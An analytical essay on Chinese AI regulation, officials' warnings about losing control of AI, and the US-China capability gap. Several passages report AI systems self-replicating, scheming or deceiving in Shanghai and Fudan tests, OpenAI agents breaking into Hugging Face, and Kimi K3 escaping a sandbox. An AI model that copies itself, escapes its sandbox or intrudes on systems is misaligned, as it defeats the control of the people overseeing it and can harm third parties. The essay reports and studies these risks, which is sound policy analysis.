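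A fast arrival of AGI would seriously weaken the argument that the Party would refuse to build it, because that argument depends on the Party recognising the danger while it can still act. The Party has the power to close a laboratory, but it would need a reason to do so in time, and the engineers best placed to provide one want to continue. If those engineers also expect AI to level off near the human level, they may sincerely report that they have built an excellent worker that poses no danger.

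The instrument argument has a different problem. Its conclusion could be right even if its reasoning is wrong, because China might acquire AGI without the Party ever having decided to build it. Officials would only have to leave the companies alone and then take over what they had made. But the argument also assumes that the Party would shape the system's loyalties from the beginning, and in this case Liang and his staff would have done most of the shaping before any minister took an interest. The Party would have to decide quickly whether to trust a system trained for someone else's purposes.

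Liang's support for open models further weakens both arguments. He told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and ChinaTalk notes that he seems to assume AGI will be open as well. The Party could not keep a published AGI for its own use, because its rivals and critics could run it too. The Party also could not suppress the model after publication, because it could not delete copies on computers abroad. It would have to act before publication, when it would know least about what the model could do.

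## What Chinese AI regulation restricts

Most Chinese AI law also applies only when a company wants to offer its model to the public. Until then, the company can train models in its own data centre with little interference.

Rules about what a model may say or who may use it are different from limits on how capable it may be. Both weak and highly capable chatbots can follow a rule to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because refusing takes very little intelligence. A capability limit would have to forbid developers to exceed some measurable quantity, such as the computation used in training or a score on a test of hacking skill. China could keep tightening its rules on speech without deciding against AGI.

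### The binding rules since 2022

Caixin reported on November 4, 2026 that China still had no national AI law. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that one had been expected in 2024 and describes the current system as a patchwork of sector rules, technical standards and operating requirements. Regulators write a new rule when a new kind of product worries them, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) usually leads.

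| Rule | From | Main enforcer | Forbids or requires | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC | No unfair price differences between customers; an off switch for personalised feeds | Outputs, treatment of users |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | January 2023 | CAC | Labels on synthetic media; real names for users | Outputs, access |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | No banned political content; lawful training data | Outputs, data |
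| Labelling | September 2025 | CAC | Visible labels, and hidden tags in the file | Outputs |
| Ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Several ministries | Ethics committees; expert review of listed projects | Some research topics |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | CAC and four other agencies | No virtual partners for children; no fostering of addiction | Outputs, access |
| Export registration | October 2026 | Commerce ministry | No export of listed technology before registering it | Transfer abroad |

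None of these rules sets a ceiling on how capable a model may be.

The 2022 rules cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and the software that dispatches workers. A company must file its algorithm with the state and assess its security if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Some of the other duties were too vague to enforce. Singer and Sheehan cite an instruction to "actively transmit positive energy". But the filing system lasted, and regulators later adapted it for chatbots.

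The deep synthesis rules extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology behind a service. The next set of rules covered generative AI. The April 2023 draft of these rules required a level of accuracy that no large chatbot could meet, so strict enforcement would have kept them all off the market and restricted capability by accident.

The labelling rules are easier to follow. A service must give AI-generated text, pictures and sound a label that people can notice, and add a tag to the file's metadata that other platforms can detect. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, Shanghai's regulator got more than 30 companies to recognise one another's metadata tags.

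An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law put AI into one of the country's basic statutes from January 2026. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2025) says the new clause commits the state to supporting AI development as well as regulating its security. The amendment also raised the maximum corporate fine for serious breaches of network security duties to 10 million yuan.

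The July 2026 rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as friends, lovers or relatives. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, manipulate users emotionally or make it hard for them to leave a conversation. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind a user who shows signs of addiction how long they have been talking. It must also assess the service's safety before launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

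These thresholds are based on the number of users, so a very capable model with few users stays below them. The rules also exclude work assistants and scientific research. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is negligible for a company like Alibaba, though regulators can also order the company to shut the service down.

### How a chatbot gets registered

The generative AI rules require a company to register a public chatbot with the CAC if it could influence opinion or mobilise people. The test is in the *Basic Security Requirements* that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024. Such documents can look optional, and Morrison Foerster describes the committee's practice guides as guidance rather than binding regulation. In practice, a company that wants approval has to meet these requirements. The procedure runs roughly like this:

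1. The company checks its training data. Its staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It writes an exam of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. It also prepares at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer.
3. It runs the exam. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
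4. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model itself and passes the application to the central office.
5. If the central office approves, the company gets a filing number and can open the service to everyone.

The limit on wrongly refusing questions shows that regulators want usable products. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that refused every question about China would fail. But no step tests whether the model can design a weapon or improve its own code.

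Baidu's ERNIE Bot went through an earlier version of this procedure. Baidu demonstrated it on March 16, 2023, and at first gave access only to invited users. The CAC published draft rules in April, and the final version took effect on August 15. Baidu opened ERNIE to the public on August 31, five and a half months after the demonstration and 16 days after the rules took effect. So most of the delay came from waiting for regulators to finish the rules.

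The best-known case of Chinese regulation delaying a leading model is Baidu's wait for approval to release ERNIE to the public, which didn't stop the company from training. In June, while most of the public still couldn't use ERNIE, Baidu announced ERNIE 3.5, a stronger version of the underlying model. Baidu lost customers and part of its head start, since several rivals won approval at about the same time.

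Registration became easier for later applicants. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials had become more confident that companies could control their models' output. They also think the CAC may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous, because a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

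A 95% pass mark is suitable for censorship but not for preventing loss of control, where a single failure could be permanent. A regulator who wanted to keep AGI under control would need a different kind of test, and ERNIE's registration reveals little about what that test would be.

### Rules that come closer to research

The ethics review measures of March 2026 regulate AI research more than the generative AI rules do. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects also need review by experts. The draft list of August 2025 named three kinds of development for expert review, according to Mondaq. One is the development of systems that merge humans and machines. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* describes the other two as the development of models that can mobilise the public or steer its thinking, and of highly autonomous decision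 systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health.

An expert panel could in principle reject a project before anyone trained the model. But the list classifies systems by type and purpose, not by general capability. A company training a general model can say that it has no dangerous use in mind, and its own committee is the first to judge whether the work raises ethical problems. Officials could intervene under the measures, but the measures set no threshold for how much capability is too much.

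On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry published "implementation opinions" on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* makes these opinions sound more binding than they are. They propose compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, while companies in low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. Users must keep the final say over what an agent does. Like the AI+ opinions of 2025, the document sets a goal of 70% adoption by 2027.

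Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the document highly significant because officials had previously treated agents as just another application of language models. That seems right, and the requirement for human oversight addresses fears about losing control more directly than a ban on certain words does. But the requirement applies to agents in use, and the government's 70% target shows that it doesn't want fewer of them.

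The first Chinese text to draw a line by computing power and size came from the commerce ministry. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three tests for a large model, any one of which is enough:

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs;
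- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, which can be performance, usage or even safety.

The largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, do pass the size test. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size test applies to models trained on "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security or social stability.

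The draft would require a licence before a company sent a covered model's weights or key code abroad. Companies already have to register such exports while the ministry collects comments. The draft doesn't stop anyone from training a covered model, and it exempts open-source technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption encourages laboratories to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

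The simplest explanation for the draft is that Beijing has begun to treat advanced models as valuable property. The other entries on the list include technology for making solar panels and biomedical products, industries that China wants to protect. The ministry also said it wanted to keep AI "under human control", and it mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone defending the refusal argument could see the draft as a first step toward capping training, because the rules would start to build ways to measure models and identify their owners, which a cap would require.

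Its treatment of the start-up Manus fits that explanation. Manus makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore when the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The following spring, Chinese officials blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it, but they let Manus continue building agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* presents the decision as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive.

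Chinese planners are also speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, which could include training. He also promised transition periods and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under looser rules, so he doesn't seem to have been preparing them for a halt. In the sentence quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng, Wang spoke of supporting the development of data, computing power and algorithms, although ifeng describes the standards as covering computing power. The law may be some way off, since in December Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus on whether China needed one.

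The courts have also focused on outputs. In guidance issued in September 2026, the Supreme People's Court expects a provider whose chatbot violates somebody's rights to stop generating the material and block the prompts that produce it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026), the guidance generally lets developers train on personal information that people have made public, within reasonable limits. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that in late November the National Data Administration published a draft that would make it easier to use data for training while still holding companies responsible for harmful outputs.

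### Has China ever stopped a training run?

There is no public record of a Chinese regulator stopping or capping a training run because the model might become too capable. Chinese safety frameworks mention loss of control, but they are voluntary.

The rules may still slow AI progress indirectly. Developers have to clean their training data, which costs money and may remove useful material. A company that can't release its model also earns less to spend on the next one. Chinese officials also give companies private instructions, which outsiders may never hear about. If the CAC had privately told a laboratory to cancel a project, the laboratory would have good reasons not to disclose it.

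Still, a general limit on training would be hard to keep secret, because several companies would have to obey it and their engineers would notice that their models had stopped growing. Alibaba instead announced in September 2026 that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

### Control when strong, growth when weak

In China's rules, control and growth alternate, and Singer and Sheehan explain why. When China's leaders think their technology is behind, they loosen the rules and use it to help the economy grow. When they feel strong, they tighten control. The two researchers divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

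| Period | How China saw itself | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer generative AI rules, delayed AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Confident in its AI, worried about its economy | Signs of tighter control alongside a push for adoption |

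The third period shows how quickly priorities can change. Protests against the Zero COVID lockdowns had revealed weaknesses in social stability, and a few months later, by June 2023, youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. Regulators softened the generative AI rules around that time. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase often heard in Party circles.

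The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only a few changes of direction. Until 2025 the economy and confidence in AI rose and fell together, so we can't tell from history which matters more. The 2026 rules on AI companions, exports and ethics look like the tightening we would expect from a more confident China, but a government may also write more rules simply because it has more AI to regulate.

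If the pattern continues, it complicates the prediction that the Party will refuse AGI, because refusal would be most likely when China felt safely ahead and much less likely when it felt it was falling behind the United States. A large American lead would then make Chinese officials less willing to restrict their own laboratories, just when they were most worried about what the United States might build.

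### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese regulators often enforce AI rules through short, themed campaigns. From late 2024 to 2025, the CAC's *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") programme targeted manipulative algorithms and then the misuse of AI. The AI campaign began with unregistered models and weak safety controls, then moved on to rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. As part of this campaign, Shanghai's regulator worked with 15 large platforms to remove unregistered products and tools for cloning faces and voices without permission. By June 2025, Mondaq reports, Shanghai's platforms had blocked or removed more than 820,000 illegal items and taken over 2,700 AI agents offline.

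A similar campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase and removed over six million items, according to a July 2026 digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. If that many products were breaking the rules, regulators must have missed or tolerated most of them earlier. Administrative penalties across the country are mainly for content violations and failures to register, according to Mondaq. In June 2025, for instance, regulators in Shanghai summoned the makers of a role-playing app because its characters had produced vulgar content.

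Enforcement campaigns make it harder to predict what Beijing will permit. Officials may ignore a practice for years and then punish everyone at once, so a laboratory that has trained models freely until now can't be sure it can continue. A sudden ban on large training runs would fit this pattern.

Enforcement by campaign would be less suited to keeping such a ban in place. A campaign against pornography can miss half of its targets and still please the leadership, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would have to hold every day, even after officials had moved on to another campaign, because a single laboratory might be enough to cause the disaster.

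### Ant, the tutors and the Bitcoin miners

In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before trading was due to begin, in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In July 2021, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which wrecked an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. That year it also shut down cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

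These cases show that an industry is not safe in China just because it makes wealthy people wealthier. The Party acted quickly, investors lost fortunes, and nobody could take the Politburo to court. An AI company's market value may therefore not protect it either.

But the government let Ant stay in business. Its payment app kept working while regulators brought the company under closer financial supervision, and in July 2023 they fined it about 7 billion yuan. If the Party treated AGI the same way, it would tighten its control over the laboratories and keep what they had built.

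China's closure of private tutoring companies is a better precedent for suppression. Officials thought tutoring made raising children too expensive and forced families to compete with one another. China could close the companies without losing a military or technological advantage to countries that still allowed tutoring, but officials who banned AGI would have to worry that the Americans were still building it. Some tutors also kept teaching in secret, and similar evasion of an AGI ban would matter more.

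Like AI, crypto mining needs buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from more than 40% in the spring of 2021 to almost nothing in July, but recovered to about a fifth by early 2022 because some miners had gone underground. Frontier AI training should be harder to hide, at least for now, because it needs thousands of advanced chips working closely together, whereas miners can spread their machines around.

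But the motives for restricting cryptocurrency mining were different. Mining used scarce electricity and helped people move money out of the government's sight. Officials were content to let the industry leave the country, whereas they have told DeepSeek's researchers to stay in China. The state also didn't reject digital money altogether, since China's central bank was testing a digital yuan while the government was driving out private cryptocurrencies.

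## How Chinese officials speak about losing control of AI

Each year Chinese officials write more plainly about AI escaping human control, though regulators have not capped what a model can do. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee addressed AI safety in a single clause. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

### Three frameworks in three Septembers

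The Central Committee promised to establish a system for overseeing AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度) at the Third Plenum, a meeting where it set out its reform plans up to 2029. Few Chinese documents carry more authority than a plenum decision, so agencies had to act on the promise. They had plenty of freedom in how to do so, because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The clause could apply equally well to an AI that disobeys its makers or a chatbot that leaks state secrets. The drafters put it in a passage on public safety, near food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity, so they probably saw AI as one more hazard to supervise.

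The Party's study guide to the decision used more dramatic language. The Economist reported in August 2024 that the guide linked AI to the fate of all mankind, called for AI to remain controllable, and told officials to abandon growth that sacrifices safety. Study guides explain a decision to officials but don't create new duties.

That September TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot exam, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Most of the risks it lists are familiar, such as biased answers, poisoned training data and fraud. The list ends, under ethics, with the risk that an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The framework labels this a future risk.

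Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle. It also proposed grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent the system is. To apply the last criterion, a regulator would have to measure capability, which the registration of public chatbots doesn't require.

Version 3.0 came out in September 2026. According to The Korea Times, its drafters wrote that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that the question of whether this could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance. In 2024 the drafters placed the danger in the future. They now describe a trend that has already begun, though they still treat loss of control as an open question.

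Under the frameworks, developers should protect their training data, test models before release, tell users about a system's limits, and make sure that people can intervene and have the final say. But companies are not legally required to do any of this.

The frameworks still matter because TC260's documents can become compulsory in practice, as the chatbot exam did. The warning about self-acceleration hasn't become compulsory yet.

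### The warning in *Qiushi*

The *Qiushi* warning appeared on November 16, 2026. As jacquesthibs summarises it, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Many people in San Francisco have a similar fear about recursive self-improvement.

The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, but *Qiushi* printed 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The word 爆发 can describe a volcano erupting or a market taking off, so the journal might only have meant a boom in clever products. But the rest of the sentence supports the stronger meaning, because it's about AI having goals of its own, which a boom in products wouldn't give it.

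Matt Sheehan judged that no outlet with the authority of *Qiushi*, a journal that Party officials are supposed to study, had used stronger language on existential risk. But as with any article in a Party journal, how far the warning commits the leadership depends on the byline.

The journal's issue of the same date shows what range of views the editors allow. Under the heading "Focus on AI", it carries an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping, who argues that AI is a machine, not a new species. He writes that people supply its data, computing power and algorithms, and he sees no clear sign that it will become conscious. He also thinks it can't make revolutionary discoveries, because it accepts whatever most people believe. He is sure that if AI had existed in Galileo's time, it would have concluded that the sun orbits the earth and found Galileo guilty.

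Zhou's argument doesn't refute the warning, because an AI could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. But he says there is no sign that AI can decide for itself to do good or evil, and concludes that people are responsible for where the technology goes. An official who read the two pieces would be told both that AI might develop dangerous goals and that it is a calculating machine whose moral direction depends on its users.

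The warning also doesn't call for slowing down. In state media, that call has come from Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. The state newspaper *China Daily* ran his *People's Daily* conversation in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry", and introduced it with an open letter that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence (Zeng and Peng (2026), in *Superintelligence development*). In July 2026, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct had always existed, according to the news site Guancha. *Qiushi* has moved closer to Zeng's description of the danger but hasn't called for a slowdown.

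### What *Qiushi*'s website had already said

In July, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website had prepared readers for the warning. On July 17, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Explaining these remarks two days later, the commentator wrote that speed without stability is reckless and stability without speed is stagnation. The risks he listed were biased algorithms, feeds that show people only what they already agree with, and the misuse of personal data. But he also wanted governance to cover research and model training as well as finished products, which goes further than the current rules on chatbots.

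His list shows that "controllable" here covers problems that a regulator could solve by fining a company. Foreign readers who worry about runaway AI tend to think the word refers to that danger.

Zhong Yan wrote about runaway AI itself on the same website five days later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up more and more of the earth's land and energy. The AI has no malice toward anyone, but it removes whatever stands in the way of its goal.

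Zhong then concluded that even if we could guarantee that every sentence an AI produces is safe, we could not be sure that what it finally does is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. Chinese regulators mostly check the sentences an AI produces. Zhong's argument implies, though he didn't say so, that a chatbot could pass their exam with full marks and still find such a route.

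He fairly presented both sides of the debate over how likely loss of control is. He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI completely escaping control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines.

Zhong's recommendations were much milder than his diagnosis. He wrote that people must not refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up its governance instead. He asked leading companies to be cautious and to define what agents may decide. He blamed the Hugging Face incident on American policy, which in his view leaves development to the market and pays little attention to safety. He criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation. So in his account, China already has the balance about right. He didn't discuss what would happen if a Chinese laboratory's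 agents did the same thing.

By contrast, Yang Jianlei, one of the scholars in the site's June essays, had wanted to dispel the myth that AI is something like a person. He warned that this confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement if it went uncorrected. He saw exaggerated fear of AI, then, as a danger to the country.

### What the security ministry fears first

Bloomberg called the September essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. He put the dangers roughly in this order:

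1. "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes, fake accounts and generated text to spread political rumours, divide society and wage "cognitive warfare".
2. Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state secrets, trade secrets and personal data.
3. Countries that lead in AI could cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and keep their models closed.

He also wrote about AI that finds flaws in computer systems and creates malware to exploit them.

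In every case, somebody else is using AI against China. Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. In her reading, Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

The order makes sense given how the Party understands its job. Bequelin traces that understanding to the idea of "managing society" (*shehui guanli*), which holds that society is unstable by nature and that the state must watch it, and sometimes suppress it, to prevent chaos. Chinese leaders learned from the collapse of the Soviet Union and the protests of 1989 to look for grievances early. Large numbers of convincing fake videos threaten the social stability they have spent decades trying to maintain. An AI takeover would be unprecedented, but they have already seen how fast rumours can travel.

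Still, the essay is weaker evidence about the leadership than it looks. Chen's ministry catches spies, so his list starts with the work of spies, and a minister responsible for science might rank the dangers differently. Here is how the main texts of 2026 compare:

| Date | Text | Danger it stresses | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Yang's essay | Misunderstanding what AI is | Treats AI as a tool |
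| July 19 | Website commentary on Xi's speech | Bias, narrow feeds, misuse of data | Only the word "controllable" |
| July 24 | Zhong's commentary | Agents that cross boundaries to reach a goal | A "real" risk, on a growing view |
| September | Framework 3.0 | Self-acceleration, among others | Raised as a question |
| September 13 | Chen's essay | Political subversion by hostile forces | No mention of extinction |
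| November 16 | *Qiushi* warning | AI with goals of its own | A threat to human survival |

The most alarming texts about losing control of AI come from writers and technical committees, while Chen, the minister with police powers, is more worried about foreigners. These fears call for different policies. China needs better AI soon if the danger is a hostile state that has it, but a better Chinese model may add to the danger of AI that nobody can correct. Chen's essay therefore supports the instrument argument much more than the refusal argument.

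Some defences against cyberattacks address both fears. A hospital that can withstand a foreign hacker's AI is also harder for an escaped AI to break into. But Chen's officers are looking for intruders from abroad, so they would be less prepared for an AI that escaped from a data centre in Hangzhou.

### Who tests Chinese models for extreme risks

The most serious testing published in China comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and then a technical report that applied the framework to leading models.

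The researchers drew two lines for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. A model that crosses the red line should not be released, or its developer should stop developing it. They tested for seven dangers and found that no model had crossed a red line:

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model past the yellow line |
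| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models past it |
| Deception and scheming | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models past it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The testers could not rule out that most models were past the yellow line |

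The report also covered collusion between AI systems.

These results depend heavily on where testers draw the line. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed the red line for self-replication, making working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The Fudan team counted a successful copy as crossing the line, whereas the Shanghai laboratory put most models in its lowest risk category for the same danger, so a regulator who wanted to ban self-replicating AI would first have to choose which definition to use.

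The results are also old. Models have become much better since the summer of 2025, particularly at hacking, so the finding that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack is no longer reassuring.

The Shanghai laboratory's red line is closer to a cap on capability than anything in Chinese law, but the laboratory can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba stop. It tests whether AI can do uncontrolled AI research, and some of its researchers also helped write the five-stage plan for self-improving AI. These activities are compatible, since people who want to build such a system safely need to test it, but it would be odd to cite the laboratory only as proof of Chinese caution.

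China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In a June 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described it mainly as a voice for China in international discussions. Britain's institute has its own testers, who get models from laboratories before release, but the Chinese association started with no comparable team, so the useful findings come from its members.

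An American company reported Kimi K3's sandbox escape. If Chinese testers had found the same thing, they would not have been required to report it to any official body.

### Worry, diplomacy or costless talk

There are three plausible explanations for what officials say. They may be sincerely worried. They may be using a worry that foreigners share to win something in negotiations, or at least to look responsible. Or they may be saying what any government says about a new technology because it costs nothing. The explanations lead us to expect different things:

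| | Sincere worry | Diplomacy | Costless talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Chinese officials and engineers | Foreign governments | Anyone |
| Timing | After accidents and new research | Before summits | When a document is due |
| Domestic rules | Tighten whatever Washington does | Tighten in exchange for something | Stay voluntary |
| After an accident in China | Officials investigate and warn others | Officials share what helps them in talks | Officials keep quiet |

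Diplomacy explains some of the timing. *Qiushi* printed its warning three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In September, around the time of their previous summit, the government released framework 3.0 in both English and Chinese, and Thorbecke thinks it was clearly aimed at Western readers. Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control. Zhong ended his commentary on runaway AI by urging opposition to stretching the concept of national security, which Beijing accuses the US of doing with its export controls.

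But TC260 had also published its first two frameworks in September, during China's annual cybersecurity week, and the first also appeared in English. Version 3.0 would probably have come out that month without a summit. Few Americans read *Qiushi*, so it would be an odd place to court them. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a series of profiles of Chinese experts, argues that even if scientists' warnings were an incompetent attempt at propaganda aimed at foreigners, they would mainly affect Chinese people, who have few other authoritative voices on the subject. Zeng's interview also reached Chinese readers first. The *People's Daily* printed it in Chinese on January 9, five weeks before the *China Daily* version came out.

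The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" reply to Amodei is also hard to explain as an attempt to exploit Western fears. A diplomat who wanted to do that would have welcomed his essay, or at least the half about safety. Two days before the essay appeared, the state-run *Global Times* had itself told readers that researchers at Anthropic thought AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig 2026) translates part of that report, which added that the researchers did not see an imminent threat. The translated part doesn't mock them. So the newspaper was willing to pass on the fear, but objected when the same fear came with a plan for keeping China behind.

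The strongest evidence supports the view that these warnings are only talk, because none of them has put any burden on a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai, whose investors include state-led funds, announced new investment in its self-training system in the same month that TC260's drafters warned about self-acceleration. If the framework's warning had reached the people who decide what the state invests in, we would expect someone to have publicly asked the company how it planned to keep such a system under control.

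Still, the *Qiushi* warning is weak evidence that officials are sincere. Frightening the public carries some risk for a party that puts stability first. Some readers will believe the warning, and if an AI later does serious damage, they will remember that officials had seen the danger. A government that only wanted to sound responsible abroad could also have issued a foreign ministry statement without warning its own cadres.

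People in different offices may also have different motives. A scientist may write an article because he is frightened, an editor may publish it to show agreement with Xi's latest speech, and a diplomat may use it the following week. My best guess is that some officials do worry, but that none has yet been willing or able to make a laboratory give anything up because of it.

### A test that would cost something

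Another framework, institute or speech about human control would be weak evidence of what Beijing believes, since a government can produce all of these whatever it believes. AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that the US and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but even that commits them to little until somebody uses it. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts through a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call.

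It would be more informative if China used that channel to report an accident of its own. Officials who told the Americans within days that a model had escaped from a Beijing laboratory would lose face and reveal something about what the laboratory had built. A government wouldn't do that if its words were empty talk, but it might do it as diplomacy if it wanted a favour in return.

We could tell whether Chinese officials are sincere or only being diplomatic if Beijing restricted AI at home without getting anything in return. The clearest evidence would be a binding rule that laboratories must test their models for self-replication and self-improvement during training, and must stop training if a model fails. The Shanghai laboratory has already written most of what such a rule would need. Regulators would then have to apply it to a company they are proud of, such as DeepSeek, when the Americans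 had offered no concession.

If Chinese officials halted a model because it had tried to copy itself to another server, even though it gave the answers the Party wants about Taiwan and Tiananmen, that would suggest they take losing control of AI seriously. It would be very hard to explain as censorship, diplomacy or empty talk. Sending inspectors into the laboratories wouldn't be enough to show this, because the Party might want them there anyway to check on loyalty and secrets.

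The lack of such a rule so far doesn't prove that the worry is fake. Officials who expect dangerous AI in fifteen years can fear it and still see no reason to restrict anyone in 2026, especially if they share Eric Xu's doubt that Chinese models are advanced enough to pose such risks. Their inaction would be much harder to excuse after a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory.

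## How far Chinese AI is behind, and why

Measurements can partly test Eric Xu's doubt that Chinese AI is advanced enough to be dangerous. In late November 2026, the best Chinese models were probably a little more than half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites this comparison and projects that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models they can copy.

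### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. It found that American companies had built every leading model on this index since 2023. For 2026, it compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because Chinese laboratories make the strongest open-weight models.

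The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used hacking tasks to estimate the gap, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

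Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data from METR, which measures the length of task a model can finish half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the method. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on the LiveBench tests, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The research firm Artificial Analysis has its own index. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, separated tests with published questions from tests with secret ones, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports.

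| Measured by | When | What it compares | Chinese lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
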